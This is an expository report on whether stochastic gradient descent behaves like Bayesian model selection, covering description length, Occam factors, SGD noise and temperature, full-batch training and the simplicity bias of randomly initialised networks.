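# Stochastic Gradient Descent as Bayesian Model Selection, and Which Facts a Network Learns as Axioms

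## What the question means: gradient descent, Bayes' rule and code length

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants train nearly all modern neural networks. They adjust a network in small steps until its outputs match a set of examples. A large network could match the same examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give useless answers on new inputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which networks memorised randomly scrambled labels for a collection of photographs, using only moderately more computation than they needed to learn the correct labels. When the labels are correct, however, SGD still tends to find a function that labels new photographs well.

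Some researchers explain this as Bayesian inference. They argue that among all the functions that fit the data, SGD finds roughly the one Bayes' rule would favor, given a prior that favors simple functions. If they are right, the explanation should apply to text as well as photographs. A network trained on text learns many facts, and the theory should predict which ones it stores directly and which it derives from a rule or from other facts.

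### Weights, loss and one step of training

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Once the weights are fixed, the formula maps every input to an output, usually a probability for each possible answer. This mapping is the function the network computes. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two internal units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs.

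The usual measure of error is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 0 bits if the network gave the correct answer a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and about 10 bits if it gave 1/1000.

One step of SGD goes as follows. The program picks a small random batch of training examples and works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss on that batch rises or falls as the weight changes. The list of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves every weight a little way downhill. In the notation of Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, the step is

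θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ε ĝ(θ(t))

where θ is the list of weights, ĝ the gradient on the batch and ε the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.80 with a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.795. On average the batch gradient equals the gradient over all the data, but each single batch misses it by some random amount. That noise is the "stochastic" part.

### Bayes' rule

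Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some data D have come in:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

The prior P(h) and the posterior P(h | D) are the probabilities of the hypothesis before and after seeing the data. The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability of the data under the hypothesis. The evidence P(D), also called the marginal likelihood, is the average of the likelihood over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. We can also compare two models, each containing many hypotheses, by computing the evidence for each model.

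For a neural network, the hypothesis can be a setting of the weights or a function. Mingard and colleagues use functions. Their prior for a function is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it. Their likelihood is 1 if the function gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the functions that fit the data and rescaled to sum to 1, and the evidence is the total prior probability of those functions. If two functions both fit the data and random weights produce one of them a thousand times as often as the other, the posterior favours it by a thousand to one.

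### Probability as code length

The same reasoning can be stated in bits instead of probabilities. Suppose a sender transmits items from a list, each as a string of 0s and 1s called a codeword, and the receiver has to be able to tell where each codeword ends. The receiver can do this if no codeword is the beginning of another. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald) gives the example a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. Of all endless strings of 0s and 1s, half start with 0, a quarter with 10 and a quarter with 11. In general, a codeword of length L begins a fraction 2^−L of all the strings. No string can start with two different codewords, so these fractions do not overlap and their sum cannot exceed 1.

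This is the Kraft inequality, and it lets one treat the shares as probabilities. Every code implies a probability of 2^−L for each item. Conversely, for any set of probabilities there is a code whose lengths are −log2 of those probabilities, rounded up to whole numbers. Hence

cost in bits = −log2(probability)

The rounding hardly matters, because a sender can encode a whole text at once. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead of arithmetic coding, a standard method, at no more than 2 bits for the entire text. The sum of a language model's log losses on a text is therefore almost exactly the size of the compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that the usual training objective for such models is already to maximize compression.

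A receiver can't use that file without the model, though. A two-part code counts the bits for both. Its length is L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with the hypothesis's help. Grünwald illustrates this by fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to list, while a curve that bends through every point leaves no errors but needs a long list of coefficients. The curve with the shortest total description is usually somewhere between the two.

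Putting the logarithms in gives the link to Bayes' rule:

L(H) + L(D | H) = −log2 P(H) − log2 P(D | H) = −log2 [P(H) × P(D | H)]

The bracketed expression is the numerator of Bayes' rule. The denominator, P(D), is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description also has the highest posterior probability. Each bit of difference in length changes the posterior odds between two hypotheses by a factor of two.

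### A worked example

The pattern 0001, repeated 25 times, makes a sequence of 100 bits. The sender and receiver know the length in advance. They have two models, "repeat this pattern" and "store every bit", and give each a prior probability of 1/2, so naming the model takes 1 bit.

Under the repeat model, the sender has to state the pattern's length and then the pattern itself. Grünwald describes a simple code for whole numbers that uses 2 log2 k + 1 bits for the number k, so stating a length of 4 takes 5 bits.

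| | Repeat this pattern | Store every bit |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the pattern | 5 | none |
| The pattern itself | 4 | none |
| The sequence, with the above in hand | 0 | 100 |
| Total bits | 10 | 101 |

The difference is 91 bits, so the posterior odds for repetition are 2^91 to 1, or about 2.5 × 10^27 to 1. (Longer patterns, such as 00010001, produce the same sequence. Counting them too raises the evidence for the repeat model by less than 2 per cent.)

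The storage model can produce any of the 2^100 possible sequences, so it gives each one, including this one, the same tiny probability. The result therefore doesn't depend on a built-in bias against storage. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, uses the evidence in the same way to explain Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

Which model is favored depends on how much data there is. For the first 8 bits alone, repetition takes 9 bits and storage takes 8 (leaving out the bit that names the model), so storage is favored by two to one. At 12 bits, repetition is favored by eight to one. If the sequence comes from coin tosses, storage is nearly always the best option. Grünwald shows that a code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits. If a single bit of the repeating sequence is flipped, the shortest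 description is the pattern plus the position of the exception. The position takes about 6.6 bits and signaling that there is an exception takes one more, so the total is about 18 bits, still far below the 101 bits for storage.

The repetition model also predicts that bit 101 is a 0, whereas the storage model gives no information about it.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

Somebody had to choose those two models by hand. Kolmogorov complexity removes this choice by allowing every possible program. The complexity K(x) of a sequence x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. The matching probability, Solomonoff's prior, is the chance that a general-purpose computer's output begins with x when coin tosses supply its program. Short programs contribute most of this probability, which *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, gives as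 roughly 2^−K(x). No program can compute K for every sequence. The value of K also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that does not grow with the data.

Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff induction* that this constant can matter, because a suitable choice of languages can make the difference as large as one likes for one particular sequence. Every workable method of prediction also favours what is simple under some code, so the claim that a network is biased towards simple functions has almost no content unless we specify the code. Grünwald defends the preference for simpler models as a strategy that can work well even in a complicated world, without assuming that such models are more likely to be true.

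### Three claims that often go under one name

When researchers call SGD Bayesian they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The weight-sampling claim is about a single training run. With a constant learning rate, SGD moves toward a low point of the loss and then keeps jittering around it, because each batch pushes in a slightly different direction. Mandt and colleagues derived the distribution of this jitter and showed how to tune the learning rate and batch size to bring it as close as possible to the posterior over weights. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong throughout the region, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss around the low point is shaped like a quadratic bowl. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that an exact match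 also requires noise of the same size in every direction and a temperature of exactly 1. A higher temperature makes the distribution flatter than Bayes' rule prescribes, and a lower one makes it sharper. Even if all these conditions held, the analysis by Mandt and colleagues would describe only the area around one low point, not which low point a run reaches.

The function-frequency claim is that if thousands of networks start from different random weights and each trains until it makes no mistakes on the training data, the frequency of each function among them matches its posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for a typical experiment, and treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs. They compared the counts with posterior probabilities from Gaussian processes, a mathematical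 stand-in for very wide networks. The two agreed closely across several kinds of network and dataset, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size. The claim could hold even if individual runs do no sampling and go straight to the nearest solution, provided that the share of starting points leading to each function matches its posterior probability.

The shortest-description claim is that training selects the function with the smallest two-part total. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested it on images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell whether the digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour and a watermark that could hint at the answer. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable. The shape of the digit was harder to learn but more reliable, and in some versions the watermarks were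 more reliable still, though using them meant memorising a whole bank of them. From the code length of each feature, the researchers calculated the number of training examples at which the shortest description should switch from one feature to the next. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. They also argue that when there are very few examples, memorising them is the rational choice, much as storing the 8-bit sequence gave the shorter total.

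What we can conclude from the experiment depends on how Marty and colleagues measured the complexity of the features. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that writing a network's weights in bits requires rounding them to some precision, and the choice of precision changes the measured length. A prequential code avoids this problem. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same inputs, and the sender transmits only the correct answers, block by block, encoding each block with the network as trained on the previous blocks. The receiver trains its own copy in the same way, so the sender never has to transmit the weights. Marty and colleagues took the length of the model to be the extra loss a network accumulates before it reaches its final performance, so "simple" in their experiment means "quick to learn for a network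 of this kind". They found that these lengths, measured one feature at a time, predict the switch, but this doesn't show that training favors short programs.

A sampler and a selector behave almost alike when two descriptions differ in length by 91 bits. When the difference is 1 bit, a sampler returns the longer description in a third of runs, while a selector always returns the shorter one. The two also count weights differently. The two-part codes in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) define a function's length as that of the shortest hypothesis that yields it. The posterior over functions instead adds up every setting of the weights that computes the function, so a function computed by very many settings can have the higher probability even if none of those settings has a short description.

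### Axioms and derived facts

Suppose a network has learned that Alice's father is Bob, that Bob's mother is Carol, and that a father's mother is a grandmother. It can then produce the fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother without having stored it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, calls the two parent facts atomic and the grandmother fact composite. In this report, an axiom is a fact that a network stores in its weights without deriving it from anything else it has learned. The two parent facts are axioms, and the grandmother fact is a derived fact.

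These words describe how a particular network holds a fact. Another network that never learned the rule might store "Carol is Alice's grandmother" directly, as an axiom. An axiom can also be false. If the training text contains the error "Dora is Bob's mother", a network can store that, apply a correct rule to it and derive that Dora is Alice's grandmother.

Some facts, such as birthdays, can only be stored. A birthday is one of 365 days, so if nothing else in the data bears on it, any network needs about 8.5 bits to store it. The grandmother fact can also be derived from the parent facts by a rule. As a toy example, suppose there are 1,024 people and 32 kinds of family relation, so that naming a person takes 10 bits and naming a relation takes 5. The rule links three relations and takes 15 bits, while storing a grandmother separately takes 10. If the parent facts are in the network anyway,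 separate storage takes fewer bits for one grandmother, but the rule takes fewer for two or more.

In a real network, rules and axioms also compete for capacity. Xu and colleagues split the information a model retains from its training data into the rules, the atomic facts the rules leave open, and a remainder that records only which examples were in the training set. They trained small language models on invented family-style relations, keeping the number of training facts fixed. As they raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400, models of a given size accepted more false atomic claims, though the effect was smaller in larger models. The experiment supports the idea of competition but doesn't quantify it, because the researchers did not measure the three quantities directly.

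The Bayesian reading is useful here only if its proponents can make predictions before training starts. Given the data and a prior, they should be able to predict the number of grandmothers at which a network stops storing facts and starts deriving them. They should also be able to predict which of two facts becomes the axiom when either could yield the other ("Bob is Alice's father", "Alice is Bob's child"), and whether a network will store a false statement that breaks a rule as an exception or drop the rule. These predictions should be more accurate than those of a much simpler theory, that networks store whatever they see most often. To make them, proponents need a way to assign code lengths to rules that doesn't depend on the result. The 15 bits above came from a code invented for the purpose, and by Sterkenburg's argument one could invent another to fit almost any outcome. The code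 lengths could instead be based on how often random weights produce each function, although some critics deny that such numbers are probabilities at all.

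## 1989 to 2018: From Bayesian neural networks to gradient noise as sampling

Researchers applied Bayes' rule to neural networks well before anyone proposed that SGD might do so on its own. Around 1990, they used the rule to choose between models after fitting them. From about 2011, they asked whether the noise in SGD makes it sample weights from the posterior. The answer depends on how strong the noise is and in which directions it pushes the weights.

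### The evidence and the Occam factor

MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) separated inference into two levels, first finding the weights that best fit the data under an assumed model, then comparing models. Quality of fit is a poor guide for comparing models, because a model with more adjustable weights can always fit better. MacKay took the method from Gull and Skilling, who had developed it from 1988 on and used it to reconstruct images. He applied it to neural networks in a companion paper.

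Take a model H with a single weight w. Its evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw

The data usually single out a narrow range of w, so the product under the integral has one tall peak, at the best-fitting value w*, with some width Δw. The area under a peak is roughly its height times its width:

P(D | H) ≈ P(D | w*, H) × P(w* | H) × Δw

Suppose that before the data came in, w could lie anywhere in a range of width Δ₀, with every value equally probable. The prior density is then 1/Δ₀, and

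evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (Δw / Δ₀)

The ratio Δw/Δ₀ is the Occam factor, the fraction of the weight's original range that is still plausible after seeing the data. If the range was 20 wide and the data narrow it to 0.1, the factor is 1/200, a penalty of 7.6 bits. A second weight of the same kind adds another 7.6 bits, so including it is justified only if it makes the data more than 200 times as probable. The penalty arises without an explicit complexity term, because 199/200 of the prior probability was on values that the data ruled out.

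A weight that doesn't affect the fit keeps the whole range of values the prior allows, so its Occam factor is 1 and it adds no complexity penalty. The number of weights is therefore a bad measure of a network's complexity, and MacKay instead counted the directions in weight space that the data determine well. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in each independent direction. If a is the curvature due to the data and α the curvature due to the prior, each direction adds a/(a + α) to the count, which is close to 1 if the data determine the weights in that direction and close to 0 if they don't.

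In one demonstration, MacKay fitted scattered points with a curve built from 60 fixed humps, using a prior of strength α that pulled the humps' heights toward zero. The number of weights stayed at 60, but the curve was too flat to follow the points at α = 6000 and swung wildly between them at a very small α. The evidence peaked at α = 2.5, with an error range of 1.3 to 5.0.

Comparing models by evidence alone fails when someone invents a model after seeing the data. MacKay's example, which he credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. Its evidence is enormous, but there is one such hypothesis for every possible dataset, and they have to share their prior probability, so each gets almost none. A model that can store any dataset is in effect all the Sure Things combined. Its evidence is low for the same reason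 that, in the 100-bit example, the model that stores every bit had lower evidence than the one that repeats a pattern.

### Counting the bits in the weights

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp included the number of bits needed to describe the weights in what training minimises. They argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of the training examples. A weight is a real number, so stating it exactly would take infinitely many bits. Their method adds Gaussian noise to each weight. More noise reduces the bits needed per weight but usually increases the error, so the amount of noise is adjusted during training to find the best trade-off.

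*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the scheme for counting these bits to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp. Suppose again that a weight has a prior range of 20 and that any value within a stretch of 0.1 will do. If sender and receiver round to steps of 0.001, naming one of the 20,000 possible values takes 14.3 bits. But 100 of those values are acceptable, so the sender can use 6.6 bits of another message to choose among them. Once the receiver has the training answers, it can repeat the training, find the same stretch of 0.1, and recover those 6.6 bits from the value sent. The net length is 7.6 bits, the same as the Occam factor. Finer rounding would add equally to the 14.3 and the 6.6, so the net length doesn't depend on the precision of the weights.

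By this argument, Honkela and Valpola interpret the total loss as both the length of a message and a bound on the evidence. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports experiments in which deep networks compressed their training data even when the description of their many weights was counted.

### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) presents an algorithm that looks for simple networks by searching for flat minima. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight settings that all give a similar small error. Many of the weights in such a region can be specified with low precision, so they take fewer bits to describe than the weights at a sharp minimum. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted it as an advantage that they didn't have to choose a good prior over the weights first.

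Leaving out the prior, however, leaves no fixed unit for the size of a region. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the function the network computes. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right answer is the input unchanged, so that its loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1 the loss is zero and its steepest curvature is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but the steepest curvature is about 100. In many real networks, multiplying the weights going into a unit by ten and dividing the weights coming out of it by ten likewise leaves the function unchanged.

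*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Smith and Le, gives the Bayesian reply, which is that the Occam factor compares the curvature of the loss with the curvature of the prior, and rescaling a weight changes both. If we measure a weight in units a tenth the size, the surviving range grows from 0.1 to 1 and the original range from 20 to 200, so the ratio is still 1/200. Rescaling the weights without transforming the prior changes the model. If we transform the prior too, the posterior over functions stays the same, because each function's probability is the total probability of all the settings that compute it, and renaming those settings doesn't change the total.

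One can also keep the prior fixed and treat (10, 0.1) as a different point from (1, 1). If a and b each have a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, the prior density at the sharp point is lower by a factor of about e⁴⁹, so the sharp version adds almost nothing to the function's total.

I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the evidence.

It does not make flatness a reliable measure on its own, because flatness without a prior still depends on the units. Smith and Le caution that the usual estimate of the evidence, which relies on the curvature at one point, changes under some ways of re-expressing the weights, though not under plain rescaling. The exact evidence does not change under any of them. SGD also depends on the units. Each step moves a weight in proportion to its slope, and slopes change with the units, so two networks that differ only in scale can compute different functions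 after the same training.

Smith and Le tested the Bayesian evidence on correct and random labels. They used 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones and a linear classifier with 785 weights, few enough that they could compute the Hessian. With a weak prior, the classifier fitted the training set perfectly whether the labels were correct or random. They compared its evidence with that of a baseline that gives each label a probability of one half. When the labels were random, the baseline had higher evidence at every strength of the prior. With correct labels, the classifier had higher evidence over a range of strengths, and its evidence was highest where its log loss on new images was lowest. The evidence tracked accuracy less closely. Under a weak prior, the classifier labelled new images correctly but with far too much confidence, and its evidence was lower than the baseline's.

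### Adding noise to make SGD sample

The arguments so far concern which minimum should be chosen. Explaining what SGD does also requires a reason why training would reach that minimum, and one comes from physics. The Langevin equation describes a particle that slides downhill while receiving random kicks. After a long time, the probability of finding the particle at a given place is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature).

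In 2011 Welling and Teh applied this to SGD by adding artificial noise to every step. In the form that Mandt and colleagues analyse, with n training examples, a step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (ε/2) n ĝ(θ(t)) + √ε V

where V is a fresh Gaussian random number for each weight, with variance 1. The noise from the batches has a variance proportional to ε², and the added noise a variance of ε. Cutting ε by a factor of 100 therefore shrinks the first by 10,000 and the second by only 100. For small enough steps the added noise, whose size is known exactly, swamps the batch noise, and the weights become samples from the posterior. The price is that they move very slowly. With steps of practical size the samples spread somewhat too widely.

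An ideal sampler of this kind would also choose correctly between minima. Smith and Le show that in the long run the probability of finding the weights in a given basin is proportional to the evidence for that basin, so the weights are more likely to be found in broad, deep basins. But reaching this long-run distribution can take a very long time. Mandt and colleagues note that the time needed to escape from a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

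### The temperature of ordinary SGD

Mandt and colleagues asked what happens without the artificial noise, since the batches already supply some. A single weight is enough to see the answer. Put the minimum at θ = 0 and let the loss near it be L = ½aθ², where a is the curvature. The gradient on a batch of S examples is aθ plus a random error. If the gradients of single examples have variance c, the error has variance c/S, and one step of SGD gives

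θ(t+1) = (1 − εa) θ(t) − ε × error

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second scatters it. Eventually the two balance, and the variance v of the weight stops changing from one step to the next:

v = (1 − εa)² v + ε²c/S

For small steps we can drop the term in ε²a², which leaves

v ≈ εc / (2aS)

Gaussian errors give θ a Gaussian distribution, with density proportional to exp(−θ²/2v). Substituting for v, and using θ² = 2L/a, turns this into

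density ∝ exp(−L/T), with T = εc / (2S)

If c = 1, the temperature is the learning rate divided by twice the batch size.

The posterior has the same form. L is the average loss per example, here computed with natural logarithms and including the prior, so the posterior density is proportional to exp(−nL) and its temperature on this scale is 1/n.

The derivation makes the same assumptions as the weight-sampling claim: Gaussian errors of constant strength, small steps and a quadratic loss. Gaussian errors are plausible when each batch averages over many examples. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction around the minimum, which it generally does not in large networks. The run must last long enough at a constant learning rate that the starting weights no longer affect the result. With more than one weight, the errors must be equally strong for every weight and uncorrelated between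 weights.

Suppose all of that holds, with 50,000 training examples and batches of 128. Setting ε/(2 × 128) equal to 1/50,000 gives a learning rate of about 0.005. At the common rate of 0.1, the sampler's temperature is about 20 times too high. A setting of the weights that is a million times as probable as another under Bayes' rule would then be only about twice as probable under the sampler. Most practitioners also use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. By the formula of Mandt and colleagues, carrying over 0.9 of each step raises the temperature another tenfold.

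The factor of 20 comes from assuming that c is 1, not from measuring a real network. The best learning rate in their analysis is 2S/n divided by the average of c over all the weights. If that average were 0.01, the best rate would be about 0.5, and a rate of 0.1 would make the temperature five times too low. It is also unclear whether the temperature of the Bayesian posterior is the right target, because sharpened posteriors predicted better in later experiments.

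With several weights, the noise can differ by direction, and then no single temperature describes the run. Mandt and colleagues work out the case where the data come from the model and are plentiful. The variance of the noise in each direction then equals the curvature in that direction. The curvature cancels out of the formula for v, so SGD spreads the weights equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones. With the learning rate and batch size above, SGD would be 20 times too hot in a direction of curvature 1 and five times too cold in a direction of curvature 0.01.

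Multiplying each gradient by a suitable matrix evens out the noise. Mandt and colleagues tried this on three small regression problems and measured the mismatch between SGD's distribution and the posterior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The matrix cut the divergence from 18.7 to 0.7 on wine-quality data and from 1,001 to 1.8 on protein-structure data. These models had at most about a dozen weights. For a network with a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries, so nobody trains large networks this way, and the noise in ordinary SGD remains uneven.

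### What the noise does in a neural network

Smith and Le tested how noise affects a network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images of digits. They defined a noise scale, g ≈ εn/S, which is twice the ratio of SGD's temperature to the Bayesian one when c = 1. They argued that the gradient draws the weights towards deep minima and the noise draws them towards broad ones, so an intermediate noise level should work best. Accuracy on new images did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as the formula for g predicts, and, for larger datasets, in proportion to the number of examples.

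This is good evidence that the amount of noise matters and that g is the right way to measure it. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because any theory in which a moderate amount of noise helps would predict the same proportions, and Smith and Le did not calculate the Bayesian evidence for the minima their network reached. They were also surprised to find that a simple penalty on large weights removed much of the gap between small-batch and full-batch training.

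Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured how uneven the noise is. In small image-recognition networks, the batch errors had an appreciable size in only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the independent directions in weight space, so the assumption that the noise is equal in all directions failed badly. In the other directions, there was almost no noise to make SGD sample. The pattern hardly changed between a fifth of the way through training and the end, so the assumption that the noise stays constant held up fairly well.

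They then asked what SGD samples from, if not the posterior. They defined a new objective Φ by writing SGD's long-run density as exp(−Φ/T), with T = ε/(2S), and proved that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is the same in every direction. For example, if the noise equals the curvature, the density depends only on the distance from the minimum, so Φ is ½|θ|². Moving away from the minimum in a steep direction then raises Φ by the same amount as moving equally far in a flat one, though it raises the loss far more.

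Chaudhari and Soatto describe this as variational inference, an approximate form of Bayesian inference, with a uniform prior over the weights and a different loss. This supports the Bayesian view less than it may seem to, because any long-run distribution can be written as exp(−Φ/T) for some Φ, and so called a posterior for some loss. Their more informative claim is that Φ depends only on the network's architecture and the data, not on the learning rate or batch size. The proof assumes that a unique long-run distribution exists and that the part of the motion Φ doesn't account for circulates without accumulating anywhere.

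Because of that circulation, SGD can travel in loops instead of settling into random jitter around a minimum. To look for loops, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded the weights after each pass. The weights stayed correlated with their earlier values over very long stretches, whereas under pure jitter that correlation would have faded quickly. They also showed slow, roughly periodic movements, and the gradient over the whole dataset remained large. Few people train for nearly that many passes, though, and Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge the gap between their long-run theory and ordinary training.

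### Training without the noise

If noise explains why networks generalise, a network trained without it should do badly on new data. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this by training a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They computed every gradient over all 50,000 images at once, which removes the batch noise. At first, accuracy on new photographs fell from 95.70 to 75.42 per cent, in line with this prediction. They then changed the training procedure one piece at a time.

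| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with a cap on the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Much of the original gap came from too few steps and from instability, which the cap reduces. The gradient penalty closed the rest. Earlier theorists had calculated that SGD with sizeable steps behaves, on average, as if the loss contained an extra term proportional to the squared length of the gradient on each batch. Geiping and colleagues added that term explicitly, computing it over fixed blocks of 32 images. Adding the same kind of penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, which fits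 the idea that SGD already has the penalty's effect.

These runs still involved some randomness, because the program flipped and cropped the images at random on every pass. Without these alterations, the full-batch method reached 89.17 per cent accuracy, while SGD reached 84.32 per cent with its usual settings and 90.07 per cent after the researchers retuned it. With a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image, the full-batch method reached 95.11 per cent and SGD 95.20 per cent. Adding random numbers to the full-batch gradient as a substitute for the noise from batches, much as Welling and Teh do, lowered accuracy from 75.42 to 61.41 per cent, though Geiping and colleagues report results for only one noise level.

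The experiment shows that image classifiers of this kind can generalise well without batch noise. Noise may still produce good generalisation in ordinary training, with the penalty and the cap producing it when the noise is absent. But the penalty reproduces only the noise's average effect on the weights, which involves no sampling. The penalty isn't a prior either, since it depends on the training data.

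The weight-sampling claim therefore looks doubtful as an explanation of why networks generalise. The function-frequency claim is unaffected, because it never relied on gradient noise. In a full-batch run on fixed images, the random starting weights completely determine the path that training follows. If such runs amount to Bayesian sampling, the sampling happens when the starting weights are drawn.

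## 2018 to 2025: The preference for simple functions in random weights

If the sampling happens when the starting weights are drawn, the preference for simple functions should already exist in untrained networks. From 2018 on, the physicist Ard Louis and colleagues at Oxford tested this by drawing weights at random, in some experiments a hundred million times, and recording which function each network computed.

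### Random labels

This research started from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), in which image-recognition networks memorised random labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained on the correct labels generalised well even without the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

Classical learning theory has trouble explaining why large networks generalize, because it treats a good fit to the training data as evidence of generalization only if the model could not have fitted arbitrary labels. Suppose there are two classes and 100 new photographs. There are 2^100 ways to label them, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a large enough network can produce nearly any of these labellings while still classifying the whole training set correctly. Most of the labellings are wrong on about half the photographs. Trained networks avoid them, and the reason must lie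 in the training procedure, the network itself, or both.

### What random weights compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued for the network itself. Their central quantity is the prior over functions, the share of random weight settings θ that compute a given function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

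Here p(θ) is the distribution the weights are drawn from, and the bracket is 1 if the network with weights θ computes f and 0 otherwise.

To estimate P(f) by counting, the researchers needed functions small enough to write out in full. Their network took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. The inputs allow 128 patterns, so a function is a string of 128 bits, one output per pattern, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units, or about 2,000 weights. It could apparently learn almost any of these functions, since it perfectly learned all 1,000 that the researchers picked at random.

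They then drew 10^8 sets of random weights. Some functions turned up over and over, and these were mostly simple. If every function had been equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would have been less than one in 10^22. The researchers measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which comes from file compression and roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads the string from left to right. P(f) fell exponentially as complexity rose. Other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave the same result.

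The preference has been proved for a single unit. Mingard and colleagues describe an earlier result about a unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Under mild conditions on the random weights, every possible number of 1s among its outputs is equally probable. With seven binary inputs, that number runs from 0 to 127, so each value has probability 1/128. Only one function has no 1s, so that function has probability 1/128, while all the functions with 64 1s have a combined probability of 1/128.

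### The bound and its limits

For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel–Ziv measure. The constants a and b depend on the network and the stand-in, but not on f. For the seven-input network, the researchers estimated a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0. A function of complexity 20 then has a probability of at most 2^−7.6, or about 1 in 200, and a function of complexity 100 has a probability of at most 2^−38, or about 1 in 275 billion.

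The bound relies on the link between probability and code length. Suppose a short program describes the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. Given enough time, a computer could use it to work out P(f) for every function and assign each one a codeword of −log2 P(f) bits, rounded up. A function with probability 1/1000 gets a 10-bit codeword, and the program plus those 10 bits describe it completely. Its Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't exceed 10 bits by more than roughly the length of the program. It follows that a function with no short description can't have a high probability. The bound is informative only if the program is short compared with the functions' descriptions, which is plausible, since a few lines of code can specify a network with millions of random weights. The version with a, b and a computable K is less well justified, and Valle Pérez and colleagues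 admit that it is "not yet fully rigorous" for short strings.

This is only an upper bound, so a complex function cannot have high probability, but a simple function could still be very rare. (There is a separate argument that the functions in a random sample usually have probabilities close to the bound.) Mingard and colleagues point out that even a uniform distribution, which favours no function, satisfies the bound, because each of the 2^128 functions would have probability 2^−128 and none needs a description much longer than 128 bits. Whether a given network is biased therefore has to be measured. If it is strongly biased, the bound implies that the functions it favours are simple.

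### Why the preference helps

Valle Pérez and colleagues next trained the network on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested it on the other 64. They compared it with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training half and so gets about half the unseen patterns wrong, whatever the target. The network made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, and it lost this advantage only when the target was near maximum complexity.

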